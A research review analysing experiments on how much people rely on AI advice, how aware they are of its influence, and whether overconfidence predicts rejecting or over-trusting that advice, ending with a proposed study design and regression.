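Suppose a man disagrees with an AI on 20 two-choice questions and switches to its answer on 12 of them, or 60%. When asked how often he switched because of the AI, he says on 30% of the disagreements. The 30-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that he underestimates the AI's influence, because the 60% includes any switches he would have made without the AI.

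But some people change their minds when they look at a question again, even without advice. With two options there is only one other answer to change to, so on these questions every second thought looks like a switch to the AI's answer. If people switch on 10% of such questions without advice, the AI accounts for only 50 points of his 60, and his awareness gap (reported minus measured reliance) is

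30 − 50 = −20 percentage points

To find the 10%, a researcher needs a control group that answers twice without seeing any advice. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment without a partner, the figure was about 4%, but that was an average over all trials. An AI that is usually right mostly disagrees with people when they are wrong, and those may be the answers they are most likely to reconsider anyway. So the control rate should come from questions where the withheld advice contradicted the person's first answer.

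A control group gives the average number of second thoughts but can't show how many this man had. If each question has a 10% chance of prompting one, he would have two on average, but anything from none to four would be unremarkable, so his true gap could be anywhere from −30 to −10 points. Averages over many people are much more reliable than one person's gap.

The question about influence also needs careful wording. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used a common type of question, "How much did the AI influence your decisions?", with answers from 1 to 5. The answers can show whether people who relied more on the AI also report more influence, but they can't be used to calculate an awareness gap, because nobody knows what percentage a 3 represents. "How often did you change your answer?" gives a percentage, but it tests memory, and the correct answer for the man above is 60%. Adding "because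 of the AI" makes it a question about cause, and the correct answer is then about 50%.

An experiment with doctors shows that agreement with AI advice can be a misleading measure of its influence without a control. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had 228 American critical care physicians choose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician read four to six difficult cases and saw AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. When the AI recommended a single treatment, physicians chose it 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they saw no advice, so the advice added 18.8 percentage points.

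Other physicians saw two or three options to consider. They chose one of these 57.2% of the time when the advice was good and 17.8% when it was poor. Most of this gap is not evidence that they could tell good advice from poor, because it would have been there without the AI. Without advice, physicians chose the same treatments 29.7% and 1.8% of the time. The AI added about 28 points when its advice was good and 16 when it was poor, and the difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

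### What asking for a first answer changes

Measuring the switch fraction requires people to commit to an answer before they see any advice. In ordinary use, the AI's answer often appears before people have formed their own. If committing to an answer first changes how people treat advice, the switch fraction may not match how much they rely on AI in ordinary use.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Everyone judged 40 pairs without advice and 40 with an AI's answer shown next to the photographs. For another 40, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

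When the AI contradicted their first answer, people switched 43.58% of the time. The published figures imply that they switched in about 59% of disagreements when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. RAIR and RSR therefore add up to about 1.43, so these people were much better at telling good advice from bad than Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were. That may be because they could look at the faces again, whereas rereading a stranger's census record doesn't help much.

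Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice could reduce over-reliance, but people in their study agreed with a wrong AI more often when they answered first (about 38% of the time) than when they saw the advice immediately (28%). People did follow less of the wrong advice that they saw, doing so on 0.9% of all trials when they answered first and 2.12% when the advice was there from the start. But the 38% also counts another 1.92% of all trials, in which people's first answer already matched the AI's wrong one, so they saw no advice and had no chance to reconsider. People also agreed more often with a *correct* AI when they answered first. The procedure let people revise their answers only towards the AI, so it is not surprising that they finished closer to it.

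The experiment can't isolate the effect of asking for a first answer, because Kokje and colleagues also hid the advice whenever it agreed with the participant. A cleaner test would always show the advice and vary only whether people answer before seeing it.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also make people more aware of its influence, because they can compare their final answer with their first. Earlier research on outside help in general supports this idea. *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) reports eight experiments in which 2,440 people answered factual questions, did other memory tasks or solved problems. Their confidence matched their performance more closely when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to get it. This is related to knowing how much the help changed an answer, but it is not the same.

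If the same is true of AI advice, experiments that ask for a first answer will find people more aware of their reliance than they are in everyday life. But greater awareness doesn't necessarily mean less reliance. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could choose on some trials whether to press a key to see the AI's answer, and they did so on 26.51% of those trials. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically.

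### Predicting one's own use of AI

People might know three things about their reliance on AI: how much they will use it, how much it has influenced them, and what led them to a particular decision. Someone could be right about one and wrong about another, and testing each requires different comparisons.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how people use chatbots for simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. In the first of three studies, participants each did four tasks and could use a chatbot for any of them. They used it for 47%. A second group, who only read the tasks, chose AI help for 33%. For easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. On five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of the second group wanted AI help, but between 21% and 54% of the first group used it.

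Yu and colleagues describe this as people underestimating their own use of AI, but one group predicted their use and a different group's actual use was measured. The researchers kept the groups separate on purpose, because someone who has just said she would do a sum herself may feel obliged to do it. As a result, no one's prediction can be compared with their own behavior, so the study can't show who was wrong or by how much.

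The question asked how people would *prefer* to complete the task, which isn't quite the same as asking them to predict what they would do. Someone may prefer to take the stairs but know that he usually takes the lift. The 14-point difference is good evidence that people use AI more than their stated preferences suggest, but weaker evidence that they would predict their own use wrongly.

People's use of AI is also hard for them to predict because it depends on what they have just been doing, which they may not know in advance. In the third study, Yu and colleagues made some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two tasks alone. Afterwards, when everyone could choose, the first group used AI on 44.5% of tasks and the second on 27.7%.

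The second study is especially relevant to whether overconfidence causes such mistakes. People expected a task to take 99 seconds without AI, and it took 93.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. With AI, they expected it to take 43.3 seconds, and it took 86.2. Here too, separate groups made the predictions and did the tasks, but on average people predicted their own speed accurately and greatly overestimated how much AI would help. People can therefore misjudge their use of AI without overestimating themselves.

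### Recalling the AI's influence

People's reports of how much they rely on AI advice partly match their behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation. With that correlation, about 64% of the people above the median in reported reliance would also be above the median in how often they followed the AI, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

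A correlation can't show whether people correctly estimate how much they rely on the AI. If everyone reported half of their real reliance, the correlation would be perfect, and everyone who relied on the AI would have a negative awareness gap. The cases in which people follow a recommendation also include some in which they would have given the same answer without it.

Tsuchiya and Baba's group averages show a similar pattern. They asked people afterwards whether they felt that the AI had guided their opinion. People who had predicted incomes gave the highest ratings and had also switched most often, whether they had one, three or five AI advisers. The other two tasks did not always rank in the same order for ratings as for switching, but the differences were small.

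Some people don't notice that an AI was involved. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that 387 of about 2,000 participants were wrong about whether they had seen an AI summary. One of them later wrote in to say they had answered "no" by mistake because they had been concentrating on other parts of the page. People can't accurately report the influence of something they don't remember seeing, although some of these participants may have remembered the text without knowing that an AI wrote it.

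#### Summaries against customer reviews

In their experiment on product ratings, Wang and colleagues looked for cases in which people credit the wrong source. People rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers measured each source's influence by how far the rating moved in that source's direction. Finally, people ranked the sources by helpfulness.

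People ranked the more influential source higher in about two-thirds of cases. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had influenced them more, and in only about 5% did they make the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so they treat it as exploratory.

The published percentages are not quite consistent. People ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases. If they were wrong to do so in about 5% of all cases, they credited the summary correctly in about 11%. They failed to credit it in another 28%, so the summary must have had more influence in about 39% of cases, but Wang and colleagues give 27–28%. Ties may explain the difference, because often neither source changed the rating.

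If the 39% figure is right, someone who always ranked the reviews first would have been correct about 61% of the time. The participants were correct 66–67% of the time, so they seem to have relied mostly on a general opinion (one wrote, "I listen to people over AI") and only a little on noticing what had changed their minds. The correlation between how helpful people ranked a source and how much it had moved them was only about 0.2, which also suggests they noticed little. The correlation was about as strong for the reviews as for the summaries, so there is little sign that people are especially unaware of AI's influence.

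The rating scale also biased the results toward whichever source came first. Suppose a woman gives a camera a 3, reads a glowing AI summary and raises her rating to 5, the maximum. She then reads glowing reviews, which can't raise it further, so the analysis attributes the whole increase to the summary. If she says the reviews helped her more, the analysis counts her as unaware of the AI's influence. But the reviews might have persuaded her on their own, and she may sincerely have found them more useful.

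#### People who noticed and still moved

In their stock-ranking experiment, Rahman and colleagues asked about influence more directly, by having participants rate statements about whether the AI had influenced their decision on a scale from 1 to 7. For half of the participants, the AI had tied its arguments to personal facts such as their job, age, household and values. It used the same evidence about the stocks for everyone.

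With personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. People also felt more influenced, with the average rating rising from 4.46 to 5.20. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, intelligence and correctness did not detectably change. People noticed the greater influence but still changed their rankings more often, so awareness of influence isn't enough to prevent it.

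People may have noticed only that the AI was using their personal details, and inferred that it must have influenced them. One result is weak evidence against this explanation. In a separate part of the design, the AI matched its conversational style to people's personalities. They noticed this too, but they didn't report more influence, and their rankings didn't move reliably further. The evidence is weak because people noticed the change of style much less than the use of their personal details.

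Everyone in this experiment talked to an AI, so there was no control group without advice. Some people would presumably have reordered three similar stocks anyway after thinking longer. But Rahman and colleagues assigned the AI's ranking regardless of what the person had chosen, rotating through all six possible orders, so aimless reordering would have moved people away from the AI's ranking about as much as towards it. Instead, people closed nearly half of the average distance between their ranking and the AI's. Assigning advice at random can therefore partly replace a control group, at least for showing that the advice influenced people as a group.

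There are also signs that people missed some of the influence. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved towards it the most (a correlation of 0.40), but they did not clearly report feeling more influenced (0.12, not statistically significant). They also tended to think the AI's advice was less correct. This is only weak evidence, because even if felt influence had a correlation of 0.4 with actual movement, we would expect it to correlate only about 0.16 with the initial distance.

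#### What doctors reported

After each case in the sepsis experiment, the physicians reported which of eight kinds of influence the AI had had on them. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely than the others to say it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. Their decisions suggest that they did use the recommendation in both ways. Some adopted it, and when it was poor, others seem to have moved to a neighbouring treatment, for example accepting the AI's advice on fluids but changing the drugs. They chose the best treatment in 56.3% of cases, whereas following the AI every time would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8%.

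A switch fraction would miss most of this influence. A physician who rethinks a case because of the AI and settles on a third treatment has been influenced without following the advice. One physician wrote that it felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision" and that this made them spend more time on the patient. People may judge such influence more accurately than any count of switches can measure it.

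Sivaraman and colleagues did not compare each physician's reports with that physician's decisions, and could hardly have done so with their data, because physicians gave no initial answer to compare with their final one and each saw advice on at most five cases. The reports and decisions agree for the group, but it is unclear whether the physicians who reported being influenced were the ones who were.

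#### Knowing that an adviser is bad

People sometimes know more about an adviser than their behavior shows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's ratings of advisers mostly matched how much they relied on them. But when people got no feedback on their answers, they relied similarly on good and bad advisers but still rated the good ones somewhat higher. In one experiment, which used human advisers, people's estimates of how often an adviser was wrong followed the adviser's record, although their reliance did not.

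Asking people what they think of an AI is a poor substitute for asking whether it influenced them. Someone may accurately call an assistant unreliable but follow its advice without realising it. Their opinion would look like good judgment, and only comparing it with their decisions would reveal the awareness gap.

### Naming what drove a decision

People who know that they relied on AI may still be wrong about why. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The emails differed in urgency, the effort they would take to write, the importance of the other person, and whether they were routine. Each person made 15 choices, for a total of 750, and then ranked the four features by importance.

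The effort required was the only feature that clearly predicted which emails people wanted help with (a correlation of 0.597). Urgency had a correlation of about zero, but on average people ranked it as the most important feature. Lai and colleagues call this "a complete preference inversion", which is too strong, because people ranked effort almost as high as urgency. The average ranks were 2.18 for effort and 2.06 for urgency, on a scale from 1 (most important) to 4 (least important).

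The finding about urgency is also less certain than it sounds. The correlations are based on only 16 emails, so a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily have gone undetected. Urgency may also make people more likely to want help with some emails and less likely with others. People chose help more often for urgent routine emails than for urgent unusual ones, although this pattern was not statistically reliable. If someone wants help with an urgent reply that follows a template but would rather write an urgent, delicate message herself, urgency affects her choices, but averaging over the emails would hide the effect.

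Lai and colleagues found another sign of misjudgment in what people wrote. People mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave for individual choices, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. They may not have exaggerated its role in hindsight, though. Someone who bases one choice in five on urgency will do so about three times in fifteen choices, and can reasonably mention it when summing up.

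Relying on people's own rankings of the features made predictions only slightly less accurate. A rule that weighted the features as people had ranked them predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves. The gap between the best and worst rules is 27 choices out of 750. People's explanations were therefore a poor guide to what they wanted, though their choices were not much better.

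People made these choices about when to ask for help before any AI had given an answer, so the choices don't show whether people can explain why a piece of advice changed their minds. To test that, an experimenter could randomly vary one feature of the advice, such as how confident it sounds, measure how much this affects how often people change their answers, and then ask them whether that feature influenced them.

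## How does overconfidence relate to the use of AI advice?

Overconfident people might reject AI advice because they think their own answers are better, or they might follow it and then credit themselves with the result. People who credit themselves this way are less aware of their reliance on the advice and will report less influence than it had, while those who reject the advice have little influence to overlook.

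The two predictions also involve different causes. In the first, people's high opinion of themselves changes how they use advice. In the second, the help may raise their opinion of themselves, even if they started out modest. Both could be true, and it is hard to tell them apart in a study that measures overconfidence only after people have used AI.

Searches of preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found no study of AI advice that uses the Generalized Overconfidence Task. The evidence therefore comes from studies that measured confidence or overconfidence in other ways. Some used difference scores that depend on skill, a problem Binnendyk and Pennycook designed the task to avoid.

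### Do overconfident people reject good advice?

Suppose a woman gets 65% of a set of two-choice questions right, an AI gets 75% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is

(0.75 × 0.35) / (0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.65) = 0.62

She should therefore switch to the AI's answer. But if she believes she gets 80% right, the same calculation gives the AI a 0.43 chance of being right, so she keeps her own answer and gets 65% right instead of 75%. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, keeping her answers would be better, and her overconfidence would do no harm.

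Whether people take an AI's advice also depends on how accurate they think the AI is. Someone who overrates herself will still switch to the AI's answer if she thinks it is right 90% of the time. Overconfidence leads people to reject advice only if they think they are better than the adviser, and people who overrate themselves may overrate the AI just as much.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who were more confident in a generative AI stayed closer to its advice, while people who were more confident in their own planning stayed further from it. Participants wrote plans and could ask the AI for advice. When they asked, 53% of their final plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's, compared with 5% when they declined.

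Confidence in a particular answer has a similar effect. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found that each extra 10 points of confidence in a first answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, lowered the chance of changing it by about 5 percentage points.

These results are about confidence, which may be justified. To test the first prediction, researchers have to check whether *unjustified* confidence leads people to reject advice that would have helped them.

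#### Overestimators who switched less

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tried to show this with 249 people from Prolific. Participants solved logic problems with four answer options. In one problem, a physician argues that his country must have fewer ulcers because people there get fewer prescriptions for ulcer medicine, and participants had to choose the fact that would most strengthen his argument. After answering each problem, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The experimenters fixed the advice beforehand to be right on four of every six problems.

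After the first six problems, participants estimated how many they had got right. The 101 people who overestimated had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people whose estimates were accurate. Those who overestimated also got fewer problems right (45% against 61%). He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves under-rely on AI.

But people made these estimates after receiving the advice, and they were estimating how many of their final answers were right. Suppose two men can each solve two of the six problems alone, and both believe they finished with four right. One accepts good advice on two more problems and does finish with four. The other rejects it and finishes with two. Only the second man has overestimated his score, although both believed the same thing. Rejecting good advice can therefore cause overestimation, just as overestimation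 can cause people to reject good advice.

When the AI was wrong, overestimators kept their correct first answers only 27% of the time, compared with 41% for accurate estimators and 67% for underestimators. If they had rejected good advice because they were too sure of themselves, they should have rejected bad advice too. They often rejected good advice and accepted bad advice, and lost points both ways. We would expect this if subtracting the score had sorted people largely by how many points they lost. The figures for bad advice are rough, since each person saw only two wrong answers from the AI in these six problems, and the difference between overestimators and accurate estimators was not significant.

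He and colleagues also gave half of the participants a tutorial, in which they did four more problems and saw the correct answers, with explanations of their mistakes. They then did six final problems. Among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. Overestimators seemed to get better at using advice, but underestimators got worse, and their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made underestimators too sure of themselves, or made them less willing to use the AI by showing them its mistakes.

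Luck is a simpler explanation. People who score unusually well are more likely to have underestimated their score, and they will usually do less well next time, whether or not they have the tutorial. Overestimators should improve for the same reason, and their accuracy did rise, from 46% to 51%. Both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no effect on reliance or accuracy that met their strict threshold for significance. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that overconfidence makes people reject advice.

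#### Calibration measured without AI

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) avoided the circularity by measuring overconfidence on questions that people answered without AI help. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that each person was over 21. Everyone pictured was either 16 to 19 or 23 to 26. For half of the photographs, about two-thirds of the participants saw a prediction from an AI, a face-analysis model called Caffe. Participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

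Without AI, people correctly classified photographs as above or below 21 about 65.5% of the time. Roughly 80% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The AI's predictions raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but 68% of the people who saw them would have done better by copying the AI.

Among people who were equally accurate on their own, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from AI advice. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Since most participants were overconfident, better calibration usually meant lower confidence.

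Caplin and colleagues also looked separately at the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong. More confident people did relatively worse when the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively worse when it was wrong. The first prediction implies this pattern, which is better evidence than He and colleagues' result because people's use of advice could not affect the measure of overconfidence.

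The confident participants may not have been dismissive of the AI's advice. Suppose the AI puts the chance that someone is over 21 at 30%. One participant would have said 60% on her own, another would have said 90%, and both move halfway towards the AI. The first ends at 45% and now thinks the person is probably not over 21, while the second ends at 60% and still thinks the person probably is, although both gave the AI the same weight. A person who tends to choose extreme positions on a slider would therefore look resistant to advice even if she took it seriously. Caplin and colleagues can't rule this out, because participants gave only one answer to each photograph, so there was no earlier answer to compare it with.

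Nobody assigned people to be well or badly calibrated, so some other trait may explain why the better-calibrated gained more from AI. General reasoning ability is an obvious candidate, but adjusting for scores on a short reasoning test hardly changed the result. The gap in accuracy between a person at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would shrink to 2.30 if everyone were perfectly calibrated, assuming that people trained to be well calibrated would use AI as naturally well-calibrated people do.

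#### Training people to be better calibrated

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried such training. Participants predicted from short profiles whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) that was right on 75% of the cases.

In the first of three studies, 94 people rated their confidence before seeing each piece of advice. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly were wrong more often, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). But people who are bad at predicting incomes will tend to have poor calibration and many wrong answers, so these correlations may partly reflect skill.

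The second study, which did not involve AI, tested three ways of improving calibration. Some of the 241 participants had to think of reasons why they might be wrong, some bet on their answers, and some first practised with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Looking for counterarguments and practising with feedback improved calibration, but betting did not. The untreated group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people in the two groups that had improved. This suggests that people can misjudge their calibration as well as their performance.

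In the third study, 57 people practised with feedback before working with the AI, and 60 did not. The practice reduced under-reliance but did not detectably reduce over-reliance. This fits the first prediction, since correcting overconfidence should mainly help people who reject good advice.

However, the feedback also gave people the correct answers, so it taught them to predict incomes. Before they saw any advice, those who had practised were right on 78% of cases, which was better than the other group and the AI. Ma and colleagues counted a case as under-reliance whenever the AI was right and the person's final answer was wrong. Someone who gets more answers right at the start will therefore seem to under-rely less, even if they treat advice exactly as before. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the practice made no significant difference to how often they switched or how often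 they ended up right.

Practice did change *when* people switched. The AI displayed its confidence, and those who had practised were more likely than the untrained group to go with whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. This reduced their errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. They made more errors than the untrained group when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Correcting people's self-confidence can therefore lead to more errors if they then trust an AI that shows high confidence in a wrong answer.

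### Does using AI make people overconfident?

The second prediction has more recent evidence, and some of the effects are much larger. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small details of films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose questions that the AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

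In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. The figures in a replication were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, and they again declined almost no questions.

In the second study, 812 people also rated their confidence in their answer after each question, from 0 to 100. Half of them earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by declining.

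| | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI available, no payment for accuracy | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 73.5 | 17% |

If we read the ratings as probabilities, people without AI were almost perfectly calibrated on average, while people with AI and no payment were overconfident by about 66 points. Payment made people with AI ask for advice slightly less often (on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44) and helped them answer more questions correctly. It barely changed their confidence, so they probably weren't exaggerating it.

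Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people how confident they were had encouraged them to guess. People with neither AI nor payment declined 17% of the questions in this study, but 32% in the next one, which didn't ask about confidence. If they were right, this study may understate how often people would normally admit that they don't know.

These participants were overconfident about their answers, but they had not necessarily become overconfident about themselves. A woman who copies an answer from an AI she considers reliable should be confident in that answer, though she may still think she knows nothing about the film. She had little way of knowing that the experimenters had picked questions that would fool this model. When the experimenters tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.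 Someone who had learned to trust better models would have been misled here without overestimating her own knowledge.

Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) that secretly varied how accurate an AI was. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the pattern. This makes it less likely that the effect is specific to films, but here too it is unclear whether people were trusting themselves or the AI.

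#### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had participants solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4o was usually right. Participants had to message it at least once about each problem but could submit any answer.

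In the first study, 246 people averaged 12.98 correct answers but on average believed they had 16.50. They could barely tell which answers were right: their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were correct and 77 when they were wrong. About 59% described relying heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the problem and accepting its answer.

The second study compared people with and without AI, and offered all of them money for estimating their scores accurately.

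| | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o (245 people) | 17.13 | 13.31 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 13.62 | 9.71 | 3.91 |

GPT-4o raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so they overestimated their scores about as much with AI as without it.

Even so, there is some evidence that using GPT-4o added to people's overconfidence. It made the task much easier, so the hard-easy effect would normally have reduced the overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for skill and for the maximum score of 20. They found a stronger upward bias among the people in their first study than among 3,543 people whom another team had tested without AI. This evidence is limited because the two samples came from different studies.

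The first study also suggests that people did not credit themselves with the AI's work. Before the test, they predicted on average that they would solve 11.64 problems without AI, and afterwards they estimated that they would have solved 11.61 without it. The second number should have been higher if they had mistaken the AI's contribution for their own.

If anything, participants seem to have given the AI too much credit. They believed they had scored 16.50 with its help and would have scored 11.61 without it, a benefit of about 4.9 points. Judging by the earlier sample, which averaged 9.45 without AI, the real benefit was about 3.5 points. They also thought the AI would have solved nearly 18 problems by itself, but GPT-4o averaged 13.65. Someone who knew they were relying on the AI, but thought it was that good, would overestimate their own score by about as much as the participants did.

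This doesn't rule out the second prediction. People had answered the question about their unaided score no more than an hour earlier, and some may just have repeated the number. The average could also have stayed the same because some people raised their opinion of themselves while others lowered it. But the result doesn't support the idea that people in general think more highly of their own reasoning after getting AI help.

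#### People who know more about AI

The news article *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish information technology research institute HIIT, gives more weight to another finding of this research. It quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was small. At 0.21, it means that reported understanding accounted for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation. This correlation doesn't show that knowing about AI makes people overconfident, although the wording suggests it does. Two other parts of the same questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, had no clear association with overestimation.

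A general tendency to overrate oneself could produce the same correlation. If people rate their own understanding of AI, those who think highly of their abilities will report a better understanding and also give higher estimates of their test scores. The study had no separate measure of general overconfidence, so it can't show whether this happened.

The Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the worst performers overestimate themselves the most, still appeared in the raw averages when people used AI. The lowest-scoring group overestimated by about 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by about 1.7. HIIT also reports that the effect "vanishes" with AI, but Fernandes and colleagues claim only that their model explains this difference by an upward bias that everyone shared, without assuming that poor performers were worse judges of their own work.

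### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the AI was, how good its advice was and when people judged themselves.

| Study | AI system | Quality of its advice | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | None; the experimenters set the advice | Right on 4 of 6 problems | Their final score, after advice |
| Ma and colleagues | Logistic regression | Right on 75% of cases | Each answer, before advice |
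| Caplin and colleagues | Caffe face-analysis model | Better than about 94% of people working alone | Each photograph, including many without advice |
| Fernandes and colleagues | GPT-4o | About 13.7 of 20 problems right | Each answer and the final score, after advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Step 3.5 Flash | Almost always wrong | Each answer, after any advice |

The quality of the advice largely determines which mistake an experiment can detect. Caplin and colleagues' AI was better than nearly all participants, so people lost most by ignoring it. Marcoccia and colleagues' AI was almost always wrong, so people lost by following it. An arrogant person who ignored every suggestion would have under-relied on the AI in the first experiment but appeared to use good judgment in the second.

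Better advice can also make overconfidence disappear. Fernandes and colleagues' participants believed that they had solved about 17 of the 20 problems. If they had copied their answers from a model that solved 17, the same belief would have been accurate. So people who overestimate their scores with GPT-4o may not do so with stronger models, even if they are no better at judging themselves.

How confident people are in their own judgment, and so how readily they accept AI advice, depends partly on the task. Most people feel able to guess someone's age from a photograph, and Caplin and colleagues' participants were too sure of their guesses. Hardly anyone remembers the color of a minor detail in a film, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had so little confidence in their answers that even a weak AI could easily persuade them. Overconfidence may therefore lead people to reject AI advice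 mainly on tasks where they feel competent. Someone who scores high for overconfidence on the flashed images feels competent even with very little information, so she might resist advice about films that most people would accept, though nobody seems to have tested this.

People's estimates of their final scores are hard to interpret because they combine what people think of themselves with what they think of the AI. Overestimation can therefore accompany either low or high reliance on AI. In a study by He and colleagues, people who overestimated their final scores had relied on AI less, while Fernandes and colleagues found large overestimation among people who relied on it heavily.

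For example, two men might each solve six problems with advice from an AI that is right on four of them. The first ignores the advice, gets two right and believes he got four. The second copies all the AI's answers, gets four right and believes he got six. Both overestimate their scores by two, the first because he misjudged his own ability and the second because he misjudged the AI's accuracy. If they had also estimated their scores on problems they solved without AI, the first would probably have overestimated again, while the second might have been accurate.

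## How should a study of AI advice use the test?

A researcher could have told those two men apart by measuring their overconfidence before they saw any advice. The Generalized Overconfidence Task could provide that measure, and earlier experiments have tried most of the other parts of such a study.

### The order of events

Participants should take the image task before any contact with AI, rating their confidence after each image and estimating their score at the end. Binnendyk and Pennycook put the task first in Studies 1a and 1b, and the order matters even more here because AI help can raise people's estimates. The instructions shouldn't mention AI until the task is over, and participants shouldn't learn their scores.

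Next, participants say how much they trust AI systems. If they answered this later, their trust might be a result of having followed the advice.

The main task should not involve images. It could consist of 120 questions about which of two cities has more inhabitants. People answer each question, and on 80 of them, chosen at random for each person, they then see an AI's answer. The computer makes this answer disagree with the person's first answer on a random half of those 80, so everyone faces 40 disagreements and gets advice that is right about half of the time, however much they know about cities. On the other 40 questions, they see a message that no advice is available. People then answer every question a second time.

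The researcher measures how often each person changes their answer on the 40 questions without advice, then subtracts this from how often that person switched to the AI's answer.

An answer from an earlier day is a poor substitute for this control. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify 216 images alone, then classify the same images one to ten days later with advice from a pretend AI. People switched in 61% of the cases where the advice contradicted their earlier answer. But the published counts imply that they also switched about 12% of the time when the advice matched their earlier answer. So some of the switches in the 61% must have happened because people answered differently on a different day, not because of the advice.

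Leaving some questions without advice, as controls, may change how people respond to advice on the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised every time or withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions. Withholding advice made people who saw themselves as experts accept more of the advice they got, and tended to make the others accept less. Feeling like an expert probably overlaps with overconfidence, so the control questions could hide a tendency of overconfident people to reject advice. The researcher could reduce this risk by putting the control questions in a separate block and telling participants that the AI is switched off for it.

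Right after the last question, participants estimate the percentage of disagreements on which they switched their answer because of the AI, so their estimate is in the same unit as the measured reliance.

### The regression

The researcher can now calculate each person's awareness gap (reported minus measured reliance) and fit this model:

awareness gap = b₀ + b₁ × image score + b₂ × skill + b₃ × attention + b₄ × trust in AI + error

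The image score is the combined score from the image task, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Skill is the share of first answers that were right, and attention is the number of attention checks passed.

The coefficient b₁ is the expected difference in awareness gap, in percentage points, between two people who differ by one standard deviation in the image score but have the same skill, attention and trust. If b₁ is −4, the person with the higher image score is expected to have a gap 4 points lower.

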